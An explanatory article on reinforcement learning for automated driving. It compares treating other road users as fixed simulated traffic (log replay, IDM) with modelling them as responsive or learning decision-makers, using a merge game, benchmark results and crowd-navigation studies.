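# Other road users as environment or as decision-makers in reinforcement learning for driving

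## What the choice is and where it is made

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Engineers working on automated driving do most of this training in simulators, where a car can crash thousands of times without hurting anyone. The program controls one car, called the ego vehicle, and the simulator has to supply everything around it, including lanes, traffic lights and parked cars, as well as other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians.

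In training, designers can make other road users part of the environment, so that the ego vehicle learns to cope with a van pulling out much as it learns to cope with a sharp bend. Alternatively, designers can treat other road users as decision-makers who have their own destinations, respond to what the ego vehicle does and may themselves be learning. The ego vehicle can learn opposite habits under the two treatments, and a single driving system often contains both.

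### One driver and its environment

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what a vehicle observes to what it does. Each action brings a reward, a number that designers attach to outcomes such as progress or a collision, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. Rewards usually count for a little less with each step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives an example with steps of a tenth of a second and a discount factor of 0.95 per step, where the agent in effect looks about two seconds ahead.

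The standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states and actions, a reward function, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state given the present state and action. "Markov" means that once the present state is known, how the traffic got there adds nothing to the forecast. An MDP must also be stationary, meaning that outcomes may be random but their probabilities must stay the same over time. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) calls this the key assumption in the definition of an MDP.

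Driving fits this frame easily if nobody else on the road makes a choice. *DriveMLP* (Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) models driving as an MDP. The state contains the map, the traffic lights, the route, the positions, speeds and headings of nearby road users, and the ego vehicle's motion. The actions are steering and acceleration. The reward measures how closely the ego vehicle matches the position and speed of a human driver recorded on the same trip. All other vehicles repeat their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does, which is called log replay.

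A real car's sensors never capture the whole state, because a parked lorry can hide a cyclist and no sensor can measure another driver's intentions. A partially observable MDP includes the hidden state in the model but gives the agent only an observation of it, so a good policy may need to use observations from the last few seconds as well as the current one.

### Several drivers

Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, objected that an MDP allows only one adaptive agent. Any others "can only be part of the environment", so their behaviour is fixed. Littman proposed instead the Markov game, which game theorists also call a stochastic game. The agents share one set of states, but each has its own actions and reward, and the next state depends on the current state and all the agents' simultaneous actions. An MDP is a Markov game with one agent.

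A stochastic game in which each agent sees only part of the state is called a partially observable stochastic game. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes driving as a game of this kind, in which every vehicle knows its own speed and goal but perceives other vehicles and the road only within a limited range. *CounterPlay* (2026) uses the same structure under the name "partially observable Markov game".

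Moving from one agent to several changes what makes a policy good. As Littman points out, every MDP has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic and doesn't change over time, whereas many Markov games have no policy that is best against everyone. A driver can only have a best response to particular other drivers. For example, merging boldly may work very well when others give way but be dangerous when they don't.

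### How other drivers become an environment

A Markov game turns into an MDP for one of its players as soon as the policies of all the others are settled. Murphy gives the formula. Write s for the present state, a for the ego vehicle's action, and b for the combined actions b₁ to bₙ of the n other drivers. Let πⱼ(bⱼ | s) be the probability that driver j chooses bⱼ in state s, and let T be the transition function of the game. The ego vehicle then meets the next state s′ with probability

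P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b T(s′ | s, a, b) · π₁(b₁ | s) · … · πₙ(bₙ | s)

The sum covers every combination of actions the other drivers might take, each weighted by its probability. Multiplying the drivers' separate probabilities to get that weight is valid only if they choose independently given the state.

T describes the physics of the road. P describes both the physics and the other drivers' behavior, so it stays fixed only while their policies do. If their policies never change, the ego vehicle faces an ordinary MDP, and Hernandez-Leal and colleagues find that single-agent methods suffice when the other agents are not learning. If one driver starts to drive differently, P changes even though the road has not. The environment is then non-stationary, meaning that its response to the same state and action changes over time. With several learners, this change is continual. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm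 for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a chain of joint policies, in which every agent's update moves the group to the next joint policy.

A car that brakes whenever someone cuts in is reacting, but it does not count as changing in this sense because its policy is fixed. An ego vehicle can learn against it as safely as against a recording. The environment can also be stationary when human drivers differ from one another. If one driver in ten is aggressive and that share holds steady, the next driver's type is hidden from the ego vehicle but drawn from a fixed distribution.

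Memory causes more trouble, because the formula lets other drivers respond only to the present state, while a real driver may refuse to yield because someone cut in a minute ago. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, consider the MDP problematic for driving partly for this reason. Adding the past to the state restores the Markov property in principle but makes the state much larger. They instead showed that policy gradient methods, which use the trips a policy has produced to estimate directly how to adjust it, give a correct estimate on average without any Markov assumption. Their proof assumes that training changes only the ego vehicle's policy, so it covers other drivers who remember the past but not those who are learning at the same time.

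### The simulator, the algorithm and the planner

A training simulator needs a traffic model to move the other road users. This may be a set of recordings, a frozen neural network, a policy that is still learning, or a rule such as the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its desired speed and the gap to the car ahead. Canevaro and colleagues chose recordings because their reward compares the ego vehicle with a recorded human trip, which would stop being a sensible target if the surrounding cars began to react. But they tested the finished policy among IDM cars as well as replayed ones, so the traffic in training and testing need not match.

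Designers can also change the traffic model alone. *DriveZero* (2026) compares two policies trained in the same simulator with the same learning objective. One trained among a mixture of recorded and IDM cars. The other also had up to ten vehicles around it that ran the same policy as the ego vehicle. Training among copies of the policy is called self-play.

The choice of learning algorithm involves a separate assumption about the other road users, whatever the simulator contains. In independent learning, each agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment. Murphy describes an alternative called centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, the part of the algorithm that evaluates situations has access to all the agents' observations and actions, while each policy still acts on its own observations. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues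 sort the possibilities by sophistication. An algorithm can ignore that other agents adapt, forget old experience to keep up with them, respond to a chosen kind of opponent, or learn a model of the opponents it meets. The most sophisticated category is theory of mind, where the agent reasons about opponents who are reasoning about it.

Engineers make the choice again when they design the planner that runs while the car is driving. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues, 2025) describes the common arrangement, in which one module predicts where everybody else will go and another then plans a path around those predictions. Because the predictions do not respond to the plan, a car trying to join dense traffic may find no gap in them and stop, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. The remedy is to make the prediction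 conditional on the plan. The planner proposes several trajectories, simulates step by step how the surrounding drivers would respond to each, and compares the results. A policy that turns observations directly into steering and acceleration makes no explicit forecast, and any assumptions it contains about other drivers come from the traffic it was trained in.

A single project can treat other road users as decision-makers in one of these choices and as environment in another. Wang and colleagues train by self-play, so every car in their simulator is a learner, and their mathematical model is a game. Their algorithm, however, is independent PPO. PPO (proximal policy optimization) is a standard method that improves a policy in small steps from its own recent experience, and "independent" means that each car's learning rule uses only that car's observations and rewards. They write that the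 method works by "modeling the other agents as part of a non-stationary environment", so their system is multi-agent in its simulator but not in its learning rule.

Konstantinidis and colleagues make a similar switch in the other direction. To model human drivers, they train one shared policy for all the cars in a scene, again with PPO, and treat the drivers around each car as part of its environment. They acknowledge that this makes the environment non-stationary and use the shared policy to reduce the problem. The trained model then simulates the surrounding traffic in the planner's forecasts, where its purpose is to respond to the automated vehicle's proposed actions.

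### A merge with two cars

The effect on behaviour is easiest to see in a small worked example. A car merging from a slip road can go or wait, and a through car in the main lane can yield or hold its speed. Both choose at the same time. Each cell gives the merging car's payoff first and the through car's second.

| | Through car yields | Through car holds |
|---|---|---|
| Merging car goes | 1, 0 | −100, −100 |
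| Merging car waits | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Suppose the through car yields with a fixed probability q. Going then has an expected reward of q − 100(1 − q), or 101q − 100, while waiting has a reward of zero. Going is better than waiting only when q exceeds 100/101, a little over 99 per cent. In the transition formula, going leads to a crash with probability 1 − q, which the merging car treats as a fixed part of its environment, like a property of the road surface.

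When the merging car trains against a recording in which the through car held its speed, every attempt to go ends in a collision, so the policy learns to wait. Waiting is optimal against that recording even if the recorded driver held speed only because the human on the slip road was waiting, and would have braked for a car that pulled out. If the merging car trains instead against a rule-based car that always brakes, every attempt succeeds, so the policy learns to go, which is optimal in that traffic.

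On a road where 19 drivers in 20 yield, the policy that always goes loses 4.05 points per merge on average. Where 999 in 1,000 yield, it gains about 0.9 points, and the policy that always waits misses that gain. The observed rate of yielding therefore matters as much to the result as the learning method, and it has to be known very precisely near the threshold where going and waiting score the same.

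The threshold depends on the size of the collision penalty. Wang and colleagues give a car a reward of 1.0 for reaching its goal and a penalty of 0.75 for a collision. If waiting were still worth nothing, going would have the higher expected reward once q passed 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Their cars can often wait and still reach the goal, which makes waiting more valuable and raises the threshold. A policy's caution therefore depends on the reward as well as on the drivers around it.

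### Four positions

Treating other road users as fixed traffic means taking q as a fact about the world that the simulator should reproduce. Recordings, rules and frozen networks all count as fixed traffic, even if they react to the ego vehicle, because training the ego vehicle does not change how they behave. The ego vehicle's learning problem is therefore stationary, and it can be trained with an algorithm whose properties are known, but how well it drives depends on how closely the simulated traffic matches real traffic.

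A second group of researchers treats other road users as agents who respond, and asks how likely the through car is to yield once the merging car has started to move. If the through car's driver sees the merging car commit first, holding carries a penalty of 100 and yielding carries none, so a driver who follows these payoffs will yield. The merging car can then go, even though the same driver would have held against a car that waited. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. An IDM car may brake as well, so the difference from fixed traffic lies mainly in whether the ego vehicle's planner works out the response in advance and uses it. The risk is that a driver who looks away for a second may not yield as the planner expects.

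If the other drivers are treated as learners too, q is no longer fixed. When both cars begin by choosing at random, going and holding each lose 49.5 points on average, so both cars become more cautious. Eventually one becomes so cautious that the other does better by being bold. If the merging car becomes bold first, the pair settles on go and yield; if the through car does, they settle on wait and hold. Each outcome is a workable convention and a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither driver gains by changing its own policy alone. But a merging car from the first pair would collide with a through car from the second, since one has learned to go and the other to hold.

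Murphy analyzes a related game, Chicken, in which two cars drive straight at each other and each driver either stays on course or swerves. If the drivers randomize independently, each staying on course one time in three, they average about 4.7 points. The average rises to 5 if they follow a shared signal that assigns each driver an action and never assigns staying on course to both. Priority signs and traffic lights coordinate drivers in the same way at real junctions, which is one reason the hard cases for self-play tend to be those where the signs don't settle who goes first.

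Someone who plans for the worst case does not estimate q. In the merge, the worst result of going is −100 and the worst result of waiting is 0, so the car waits, however polite the local drivers are. Littman built a learning algorithm on this principle and tested it in a two-player soccer game on a grid of 20 squares. An ordinary learner trained against random moves won 99.4 per cent of its games against a random player and 26.1 per cent against a simple hand-written one. Littman then stopped its learning and trained a challenger to beat it, and it won no games against that challenger. The worst-case learner, also trained against random moves, won 35 per cent of its games against a challenger trained to beat it. Worst-case planning suits soccer because one side's gain is the other's loss. Two drivers at a merge both want to avoid a crash, and Littman noted that the two-player version leaves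 out cooperation.

The first disagreement is over whether other road users should also learn during training. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues warn that the guarantees for single-agent methods no longer hold once other agents adapt, and *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey of traffic simulation, still lists this among the main challenges for multi-agent training. Wang and colleagues nevertheless chose independent PPO for its simplicity and effectiveness. It is also unclear whether training alongside other learning agents produces a better driver. *TerraZero* (2026) describes a policy trained only by self-play that outscored the top dedicated planners on nuPlan's reactive test, a leading benchmark, while *DriveZero* found no consistent advantage for self-play over a mixture of recorded and IDM cars. The nuPlan test surrounds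 the car with IDM traffic, so a high score there is little evidence of how the policy would perform among drivers who follow a different convention.

Safety divides them more sharply, because a policy can earn a high average reward and still crash. In the merge, a policy that goes every time and collides once in 200 attempts still earns an average of 0.495 points per attempt. This is more than waiting earns, so any method that maximizes expected reward will prefer it. A larger collision penalty lowers the crash rate that such a method will accept, but not to zero, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that very large penalties for very rare accidents also make the learning signal extremely noisy. They leave comfort and negotiation to the learned policy and use fixed constraints, which no reward can outweigh, to avoid collisions.

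## Treating other road users as fixed traffic

Treating other road users as fixed traffic simplifies the learning problem to an ordinary MDP, which engineers can tackle with PPO or any other single-agent method. If the policy gets worse halfway through training, they can look for the fault in the reward, the network or the settings, because the traffic behaves as it did at the start.

The traffic can also be replayed from recordings of real driving. The nuPlan dataset, which supplies the benchmark of the same name, holds more than 1,500 hours of human driving from Las Vegas, Pittsburgh, Boston and Singapore. A replayed car hesitates, drifts in its lane and brakes late where its driver did, without anyone having to model human driving first. Replay makes tests repeatable as well. Two planners tested on the same recording face the same traffic movements, so any difference between their scores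 comes from the planners.

A single automated car is unlikely to change the driving habits of people in a city. Other drivers will react to it, but the assumption of fixed traffic fails only if those habits change because of automated cars.

### How the traffic moves

A nuPlan drive lasts 15 seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second. The ego vehicle starts at the recorded position and speed of the human driver's car. At each step, the policy chooses steering and acceleration, a simple motion model computes the ego vehicle's new position, and log replay moves the other road users to their positions in the next frame of the recording. nuPlan scores planners once in this traffic and once in a reactive mode, where IDM drives the other vehicles (*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, 2023).

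Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced IDM as a single-lane model and used it to reproduce traffic jams on German freeways. It gives a car's acceleration as

dv/dt = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²], where s\* = s₀ + vT + v·Δv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the driver's desired speed, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv the speed at which that gap is closing. The driver's maximum acceleration is a, comfortable braking is b, s₀ is the smallest acceptable gap and T is the time gap the driver prefers to the car ahead. The term (v/v₀)⁴ reduces acceleration as the car nears the desired speed; *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (2008) also fixes the exponent at 4. The term (s\*/s)² slows the car as the gap shrinks towards the desired gap, s\*.

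Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s, with a desired speed of 15 m/s, is following a car travelling at 8 m/s. If a and b are both 2 m/s², the smallest gap is 1 m and the headway is 1.5 seconds, the desired gap is 1 + 15 + 5 = 21 m. With an actual gap of 30 m, the acceleration is 2 × (1 − 0.20 − 0.49), or about 0.6 m/s², so the following car still speeds up slightly. If the ego vehicle then merges into that gap at 8 m/s, 10.5 m ahead of the following car, the desired gap is still 21 m, which is now twice the actual gap. The acceleration becomes 2 × (1 − 0.20 − 4) = −6.4 m/s², which is very hard braking.

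The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) formula does not take neighbouring lanes into account, so an IDM car makes no room for a car waiting on a slip road, but it always brakes once that car is in front of it. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, describes an IDM planner as essentially adaptive cruise control. The cars follow the centre of their lane, so they never swerve, change lanes or edge around an obstacle.

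A neural network trained on human driving and then frozen can do those things. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) describes one such network, SMART, which drives a whole scene. Its designers reduced recorded motion to a vocabulary of half-second movements. At every step the network predicts the next movement for every road user at once, the simulator carries out those movements, and the network predicts again from the new positions. It learned by behaviour cloning, or copying what the recorded humans did next. *Driving is a Game* (2025) tests planners in SMART traffic as well as in replay and IDM traffic, using a version of SMART that an earlier project had retrained on nuPlan with a vocabulary of 1,024 movements. An engineer could also train a policy in such traffic.

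Replaying recorded human driving among simulated cars is one way to compare these traffic models. *nuPlan-R* (2025) reports that on nuPlan's Test14-random test set, the recorded human driving scores 94.03 out of 100 when the surrounding cars are also replayed, 75.86 when IDM drives them, and 94.25 when a learned traffic model does. The human's path was safe among the real drivers but is often unsafe among IDM cars, which turn up in places where the real cars never were. The test is limited because the replayed human cannot respond to anything, and a traffic model that merely reproduced the recording would score very well.

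*Rectify, Don't Regret* (Yadav, Bohn and Meisen, 2026) reports an attempt to replace replayed neighbours with simulated ones when training networks, without reinforcement learning, to predict an ego vehicle's path over six seconds. The simulated cars largely followed their recorded paths, and the ego vehicle did about equally well with either, so the researchers kept replay, which takes less computation. This result supports using replay when the ego vehicle stays close to its recorded path. It also suggests that a network trained to copy recordings may not react much when another vehicle departs from them.

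Many training systems mix these models. DriveRL, the simulator and training method that Xiaomi's engineers built for *DriveZero*, runs 2,048 simulated worlds on each of 96 processors. Half the worlds use replayed traffic and half use IDM, but pedestrians and cyclists follow their recordings in both. Because sudden braking is rare in the data, the engineers also select 3 per cent of the vehicles directly ahead of the ego vehicle at the start of a drive to brake at random. Every 0.2 seconds, each of these vehicles has a 5 per cent chance of braking at up to 10 m/s² until it stops, which makes it almost certain to do so during a 22-second drive.

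### DriveMLP and the human path

Canevaro and colleagues train their policy, DriveMLP, by replay alone, because its reward compares the ego vehicle with the recorded human driver at the same moment. Write δ for the distance between the two cars, κ for the distance the human covered since the previous step, and v and v_h for the speeds of the ego vehicle and the human. With the settings they used, the reward at each step is

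r = 0.7 · exp(−δ / 3κ) + 0.3 · exp(−|v − v_h| / 4)

with a tiny constant added to κ so that a stationary human does not cause a division by zero. A perfect match earns 1. If the ego vehicle is 3 m away from the human's position and the human moved 1 m in the last step, the position part of the formula gives exp(−1), or 0.37. If the human moved 3 m, the same error gives 0.72, because small mistakes in control carry a fast car further. The scaling matters a great deal. When Canevaro and colleagues penalized the raw distance instead, the score in replayed traffic fell from 90.38 to 50.49.

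Rewarding the ego vehicle for following the human driver's recorded path makes sense only if the other vehicles move as they did in the recording. Suppose the human let a van go by and then pulled out behind it. In reactive traffic, an ego vehicle that edged forward too soon might cause the van to stop. The recorded path would then lead into the back of the stationary van, and the ego vehicle would still earn reward for following it. This can't happen in replay, where the van always goes by.

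Even in replay, the reference becomes less meaningful as the ego vehicle strays from it. Canevaro and colleagues therefore end a training drive early, with a penalty of 1, if the ego vehicle leaves the drivable area, overlaps another road user or an obstacle, or differs in speed from the human by more than 100 per cent while the human is moving faster than 1 m/s. As defined, the speed rule applies to a car going more than twice as fast as the human but not to one that has stopped, since a stopped car's speed differs by exactly 100 per cent. Only the shrinking reward discourages the ego vehicle from falling behind. The score in replayed traffic dropped to 80.08 without the collision rule, 80.76 without the off-road rule and 86.92 without the speed rule.

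Canevaro and colleagues trained the policy with PPO on roughly 270,000 recorded scenes, which took about 30 hours on four graphics processors. They compared it with imitation-learning planners on Val14, a nuPlan test set of 1,118 drives. The nuPlan score combines progress, safety margins, speed and comfort, and is zero for a drive with a serious fault, such as a collision that the ego vehicle caused.

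| Planner | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic (IDM) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 84.27 | 76.95 | 7.32 |
| PLUTO, without rule-based refinement | 88.89 | 78.11 | 10.78 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.87 | 82.80 | 7.07 |
| Flow Planner | 90.43 | 83.31 | 7.12 |
| DriveMLP | 90.38 | 86.51 | 3.87 |

DriveMLP and Flow Planner score about the same in replayed traffic, but DriveMLP's score drops about half as much when the other cars react. DriveMLP's network has 2.3 million parameters and Flow Planner's has 14.3 million, so size does not explain the smaller drop. When Canevaro and colleagues trained DriveMLP's network by plain behaviour cloning, it scored 53.64 in replayed traffic and 32.36 in reactive traffic.

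Canevaro and colleagues offer a hypothesis for the smaller loss. An imitation planner learns from recorded moments in which the positions of the surrounding cars are strongly correlated with what the human did next. It may learn to infer the right action from those positions, which works until the other cars move differently. During training, DriveMLP's own steering and braking affect the situations it encounters next, and this may lead it to rely more on its own motion. In support, Canevaro and colleagues point out that giving DriveMLP its own speed, acceleration and steering angle raised its score in replayed traffic from 78.79 to 90.38. The same information lowered a behaviour-cloned transformer's score from 61.25 to 54.76.

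A simpler explanation is that DriveMLP's training included recovering from its own errors. When Canevaro and colleagues added strong random noise to the controls, DriveMLP still scored above 82 in reactive traffic, while Diffusion Planner dropped to nearly 40. A planner that recovers well from a disturbance should also perform better when IDM cars force it off its usual path. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to measure directly how much each planner's actions depend on the positions of the surrounding cars.

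The advantage is also uneven. On the smaller Test14 set, DriveMLP beat Flow Planner 87.06 to 82.93 in reactive traffic but lost 86.38 to 89.88 in replayed traffic. On the larger set of interPlan, a benchmark that adds difficult and unusual interactions to nuPlan scenes, Flow Planner led 61.82 to 58.43. The failures that Canevaro and colleagues show include late braking, collisions from the side, and waiting at an intersection through a short gap that the human driver had used.

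### CaRL and rewards without a recording

If a reward doesn't depend on the human's path, engineers are free to choose the traffic. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) reward a policy for the percentage of its route that it completes in each step, multiplied by penalty factors between 0 and 1 for faults such as speeding or leaving the lane. For example, a car that covers 1 per cent of its route while driving 4 km/h over the limit earns half a point, because the speeding factor falls steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 8 km/h of excess. A collision ends the drive, so the policy loses any further reward, and it also loses one point.

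They trained separate policies for two simulators. CARLA is a three-dimensional simulator in which background traffic drives at up to 80 km/h, and the researchers placed scripted hazards along the routes, such as a car that runs a red light whatever the ego vehicle does. In nuPlan, each training drive had an equal chance of using replayed or IDM vehicles. All other road users followed the recording in both cases. IDM traffic was considerably slower to simulate than replayed traffic.

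nuPlan needed one change to the reward. A policy may finish its route before the 15 seconds are up, and then has nothing left to lose by crashing. Jaeger and colleagues found that policies drove aggressively to make quick progress, and they fixed this by awarding 60 of the 100 available points simply for lasting to the end without a serious fault.

The resulting policy scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic on Val14. A second version, with twice the training and a reward modelled on the nuPlan score, reached 93.87 and 93.12. It was the first purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed, a strong rule-based planner, in both kinds of traffic. CaRL's scores in the two kinds of traffic differ by less than a point, compared with almost four points for DriveMLP, as one would expect of a policy trained in both. But the two projects also used different rewards and amounts of training,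 so the training traffic may not explain the whole difference.

The traffic model can also determine whether a reward works. Jaeger and colleagues discuss an earlier project whose reward penalized only collisions and leaving the road. In reactive traffic, the best policy under that reward is to stay parked, because everyone else will stop. In replayed traffic, other cars hit a parked car from behind, so the policy has a reason to move. Replayed traffic also helped the second version of CaRL, whose reward gave full scores for speed, comfort and safety margins to a car that never set off. Early trials with this reward went badly in CARLA. Training overcame this problem in nuPlan, where every drive begins at the human's speed and the replayed cars behind don't stop.

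### When the ego vehicle leaves the recording

A recorded car cannot brake, so it may hit the ego vehicle from behind if the ego vehicle drives more slowly than the human did. Suppose the human drove through a junction at 10 m/s, but the ego vehicle slows to 5 m/s because its view is blocked. Two seconds later, it is 10 m behind the human's recorded position, and the car that was following the human has hit it. Under DriveMLP's rules, the collision ends the drive with a penalty, although on a real road the following driver would have slowed down. This can teach a policy that driving more carefully than the human did is dangerous.

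Jaeger and colleagues ignore any collision that happens while the ego vehicle is stationary, since replayed cars make some of these collisions unavoidable. Collisions still count if the ego vehicle is moving when it is struck. The failures they show in nuPlan include a replayed vehicle hitting the ego vehicle's rear side during a turn across traffic, and the ego vehicle colliding with replayed pedestrians as it swerved off the road to avoid them.

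Cars that come into view several seconds into a recording cause a different problem. A simulator normally adds them at the place and time where they first appeared. If the ego vehicle has left the human driver's path by then, it may be in that spot. The new car then appears on top of it, causing a crash that no driving skill could have prevented.

Xiaomi's engineers added an entry check to DriveRL to prevent this. The simulator admits a late car only if it is present in the current frame of the recording and does not overlap any road user already in view. The ego vehicle must also be within 5 m of the human driver's position and within 0.35 radians (about 20 degrees) of the human driver's heading. Once admitted, the car follows its recorded path.

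The check removes crashes from which the policy learns nothing, but it can also thin out the traffic. At 10 m/s, an ego vehicle half a second behind the human is 5 m away, and a policy that drives a little more slowly or quickly than the human could spend much of a drive outside the limit. New cars would then not enter, and the policy would train on a road with less traffic than the real one. The check also doesn't help once a replayed car has entered, because that car still can't respond to the ego vehicle.

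### Traffic that always gives way

IDM cars respond to other vehicles, but in the same way every time. In the worked example, the ego vehicle cut into a gap half the size that the driver behind wanted, and the car behind braked at 6.4 m/s² with no delay or inattention. A policy trained among such cars can learn to pull out in front of people because the other car always brakes to prevent a crash. Distelzweig and colleagues call IDM traffic predictable, cooperative and uniform, and warn that a policy trained in it can learn to exploit its regularities. They built a benchmark with several kinds of traffic to test for such exploitation.

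The same uniformity can inflate the score of a planner built on similar rules. *nuPlan-R* replaced IDM traffic with a learned model on a set of difficult drives, and the score of a planner that itself used IDM fell from 62.26 to 57.49. Diffusion Planner, which learned from human recordings, rose from 68.83 to 75.70. Part of that rise may come from the new traffic resembling the planner's training data, so the comparison does not establish which traffic is more realistic. Still, the choice of traffic can change a planner's score by more than the differences that often separate leading planners.

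IDM traffic is not always easy to drive in, either. Jaeger and colleagues found that IDM cars regularly block the road in nuPlan and keep the ego vehicle from making progress. A human driver might edge around the obstruction or wave the other car through, but an IDM car can only follow its lane and wait, so the ego vehicle gets no practice in resolving the situation with another driver.

Mixing replay with IDM prevents a policy from relying completely on either, but the mixing ratio is itself an assumption about how often other drivers yield. In the merge example, the best decision depended on q, the probability that the through car yields. If every IDM driver brakes and every replayed driver holds speed, a half-and-half mixture sets q at 50 per cent. The merging car would then learn to wait with a collision penalty of 100, and to go with Wang and colleagues' milder penalty. Neither behaviour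 would reflect how often real drivers yield, because the engineers chose the ratio rather than measuring it. For real-world deployment, Xiaomi's team uses the self-play version of DriveRL instead, arguing that replayed and rule-based cars do not respond as real drivers do.

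## Treating other road users as decision-makers who respond

Treating other road users as decision-makers means modeling how they respond to the ego vehicle, either in its planner or in the traffic it trains among. In the merge example, the probability q that the through car yields then depends on what the merging car does.

### The freezing robot problem

Much of the argument for this position comes from research on robots in crowds. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) studied how a robot freezes when it predicts people's movements without accounting for its own plan. People get through the same crowds because they make room for one another.

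*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that better prediction does not solve the problem. Suppose the planner knows exactly which path each of n people will take, and picks the robot path with the lowest total of length and collision penalties. As n grows, that total must rise, because other people's paths fill more of a floor that stays the same size. Even with perfect predictions, a dense enough crowd leaves no free path. Uncertain predictions make this worse, because they spread each person over a larger area.

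The same thing happens when a car tries to merge in a traffic jam. If the cars in the main lane are 2 m apart and all move at the same speed, a perfect forecast will never include a gap long enough for a 4.5 m car. But if one driver slows by 1 m/s for five seconds, the gap ahead grows to 7 m.

Trautman's remedy is to predict the robot and the people together. The model starts with a separate probability for each one's path and multiplies them. It then multiplies the result by a factor for every pair and every moment,

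1 − α · exp(−d² / 2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the model rules out near-collisions. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when two paths touch, 0.40 when they are h apart and almost 1 at three times that distance. The most probable combination of paths is therefore one in which everybody bends a little. The robot follows its own part of that combination and recalculates as new observations arrive.

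Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested the idea in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months they collected 488 runs in which a wheeled robot had to cross 6 m of floor among unscripted pedestrians. An operator stopped the robot if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, and the team counted these runs as unsafe. A planner that predicted each person independently was unsafe in 63 per cent of 126 runs, often because it crept along the walls to avoid people. With the cooperative factor added, it was unsafe in 19 per cent of 108 runs. A cruder cooperative planner, which assumed that each person had a single known destination, was unsafe in 28 per cent of 89 runs, so modelling cooperation helped more than modelling individuals well.

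A fourth planner drove straight ahead and slowed or stopped for anyone in the way. It was never unsafe, but it made no progress in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre.

These results apply only partly to roads. The robot could stop within half a second, so it could safely move towards people to see whether they would make room. A car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs 2.5 seconds and almost 19 m to stop. People also had to notice the robot. Diners could hardly see the first version, a low base carrying a camera and a laptop, unless the crowd was thin, so the team had to add a torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

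### Inferring what another driver intends

The most modest way to treat a driver as a decision-maker is to assume an intention that the ego vehicle can't see, such as turning left or letting someone in. The planning problem is then a partially observable MDP in which the intention, θ, is part of the hidden state. The planner keeps a belief b(θ), which is a probability for each possible intention, and updates it by Bayes' rule whenever the driver does something. If the driver takes action o in situation s, the new belief is

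b′(θ) ∝ P(o | s, θ) · b(θ)

The task is to find the policy that maps beliefs and visible positions to actions with the highest expected total reward. Engineers first need a list of possible intentions, a model of how a driver with each intention behaves, and a starting belief.

Merging planners have used quite small hidden states to describe other drivers. In *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019) give each driver on the main lane a cooperation level, which governs how the driver reacts to the merging car, and study how a reinforcement learning policy can benefit from it. An earlier planner by Hubmann and others modelled the surrounding cars with IDM and used a classifier to estimate whether a driver was already treating the ego vehicle as the car in front. In *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging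 in Dense Traffic*, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2020) call the earlier planner's results promising but doubt that it could handle very dense traffic, because the number of possible futures it must search grows exponentially with the number of cars.

### Predictions that depend on the plan

A road user's hidden intention may have nothing to do with the ego vehicle. Conditional prediction makes the forecast of other road users depend on the ego vehicle's planned trajectory τ. An ordinary planner chooses the τ with the highest expected reward when the others' future y is drawn from P(y | past), whereas a conditional planner draws y from P(y | past, τ).

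Trautman considered this approach and rejected it, because a model in which everyone gives way to the robot would imply that the robot controls the crowd, and would make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous. This objection applies only to models in which people always give way. A conditional forecast can also include drivers who refuse, if engineers learn from real driving how often that happens.

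Konstantinidis and colleagues learned their simulated drivers from the INTERACTION dataset, which holds recordings of 36,279 vehicles at 11 roundabouts, junctions and merges. They did not have to write down what human drivers want, because their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, recovers a reward from the recordings. One network, the discriminator, learns to tell recorded driving from simulated driving. If D is the probability it gives that a piece of driving is real, the simulated driver's reward is

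log D − log(1 − D) + c

A driver that the discriminator can't tell from a human has a D of 0.5 and receives a reward of c, while one with a D of 0.1 receives about c − 2.2. With c at zero, rewards were negative on average, and the simulated cars learned to drive off the road immediately to stop accumulating negative rewards. Setting c to 5 fixed this.

In ten-second simulations of test scenes, 0.65 per cent of the resulting drivers collided, compared with 10.61 per cent of drivers trained by behaviour cloning. Their average position errors were closer, at 13.6 m and 14.4 m, so two models can match recorded positions about equally well but differ greatly in how well they avoid other cars. Neither figure measures how often a driver yields when someone pulls out, which matters most for merging. Konstantinidis and colleagues also set the ego vehicle's paths in the forecasts by hand and left the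 planner itself to future work.

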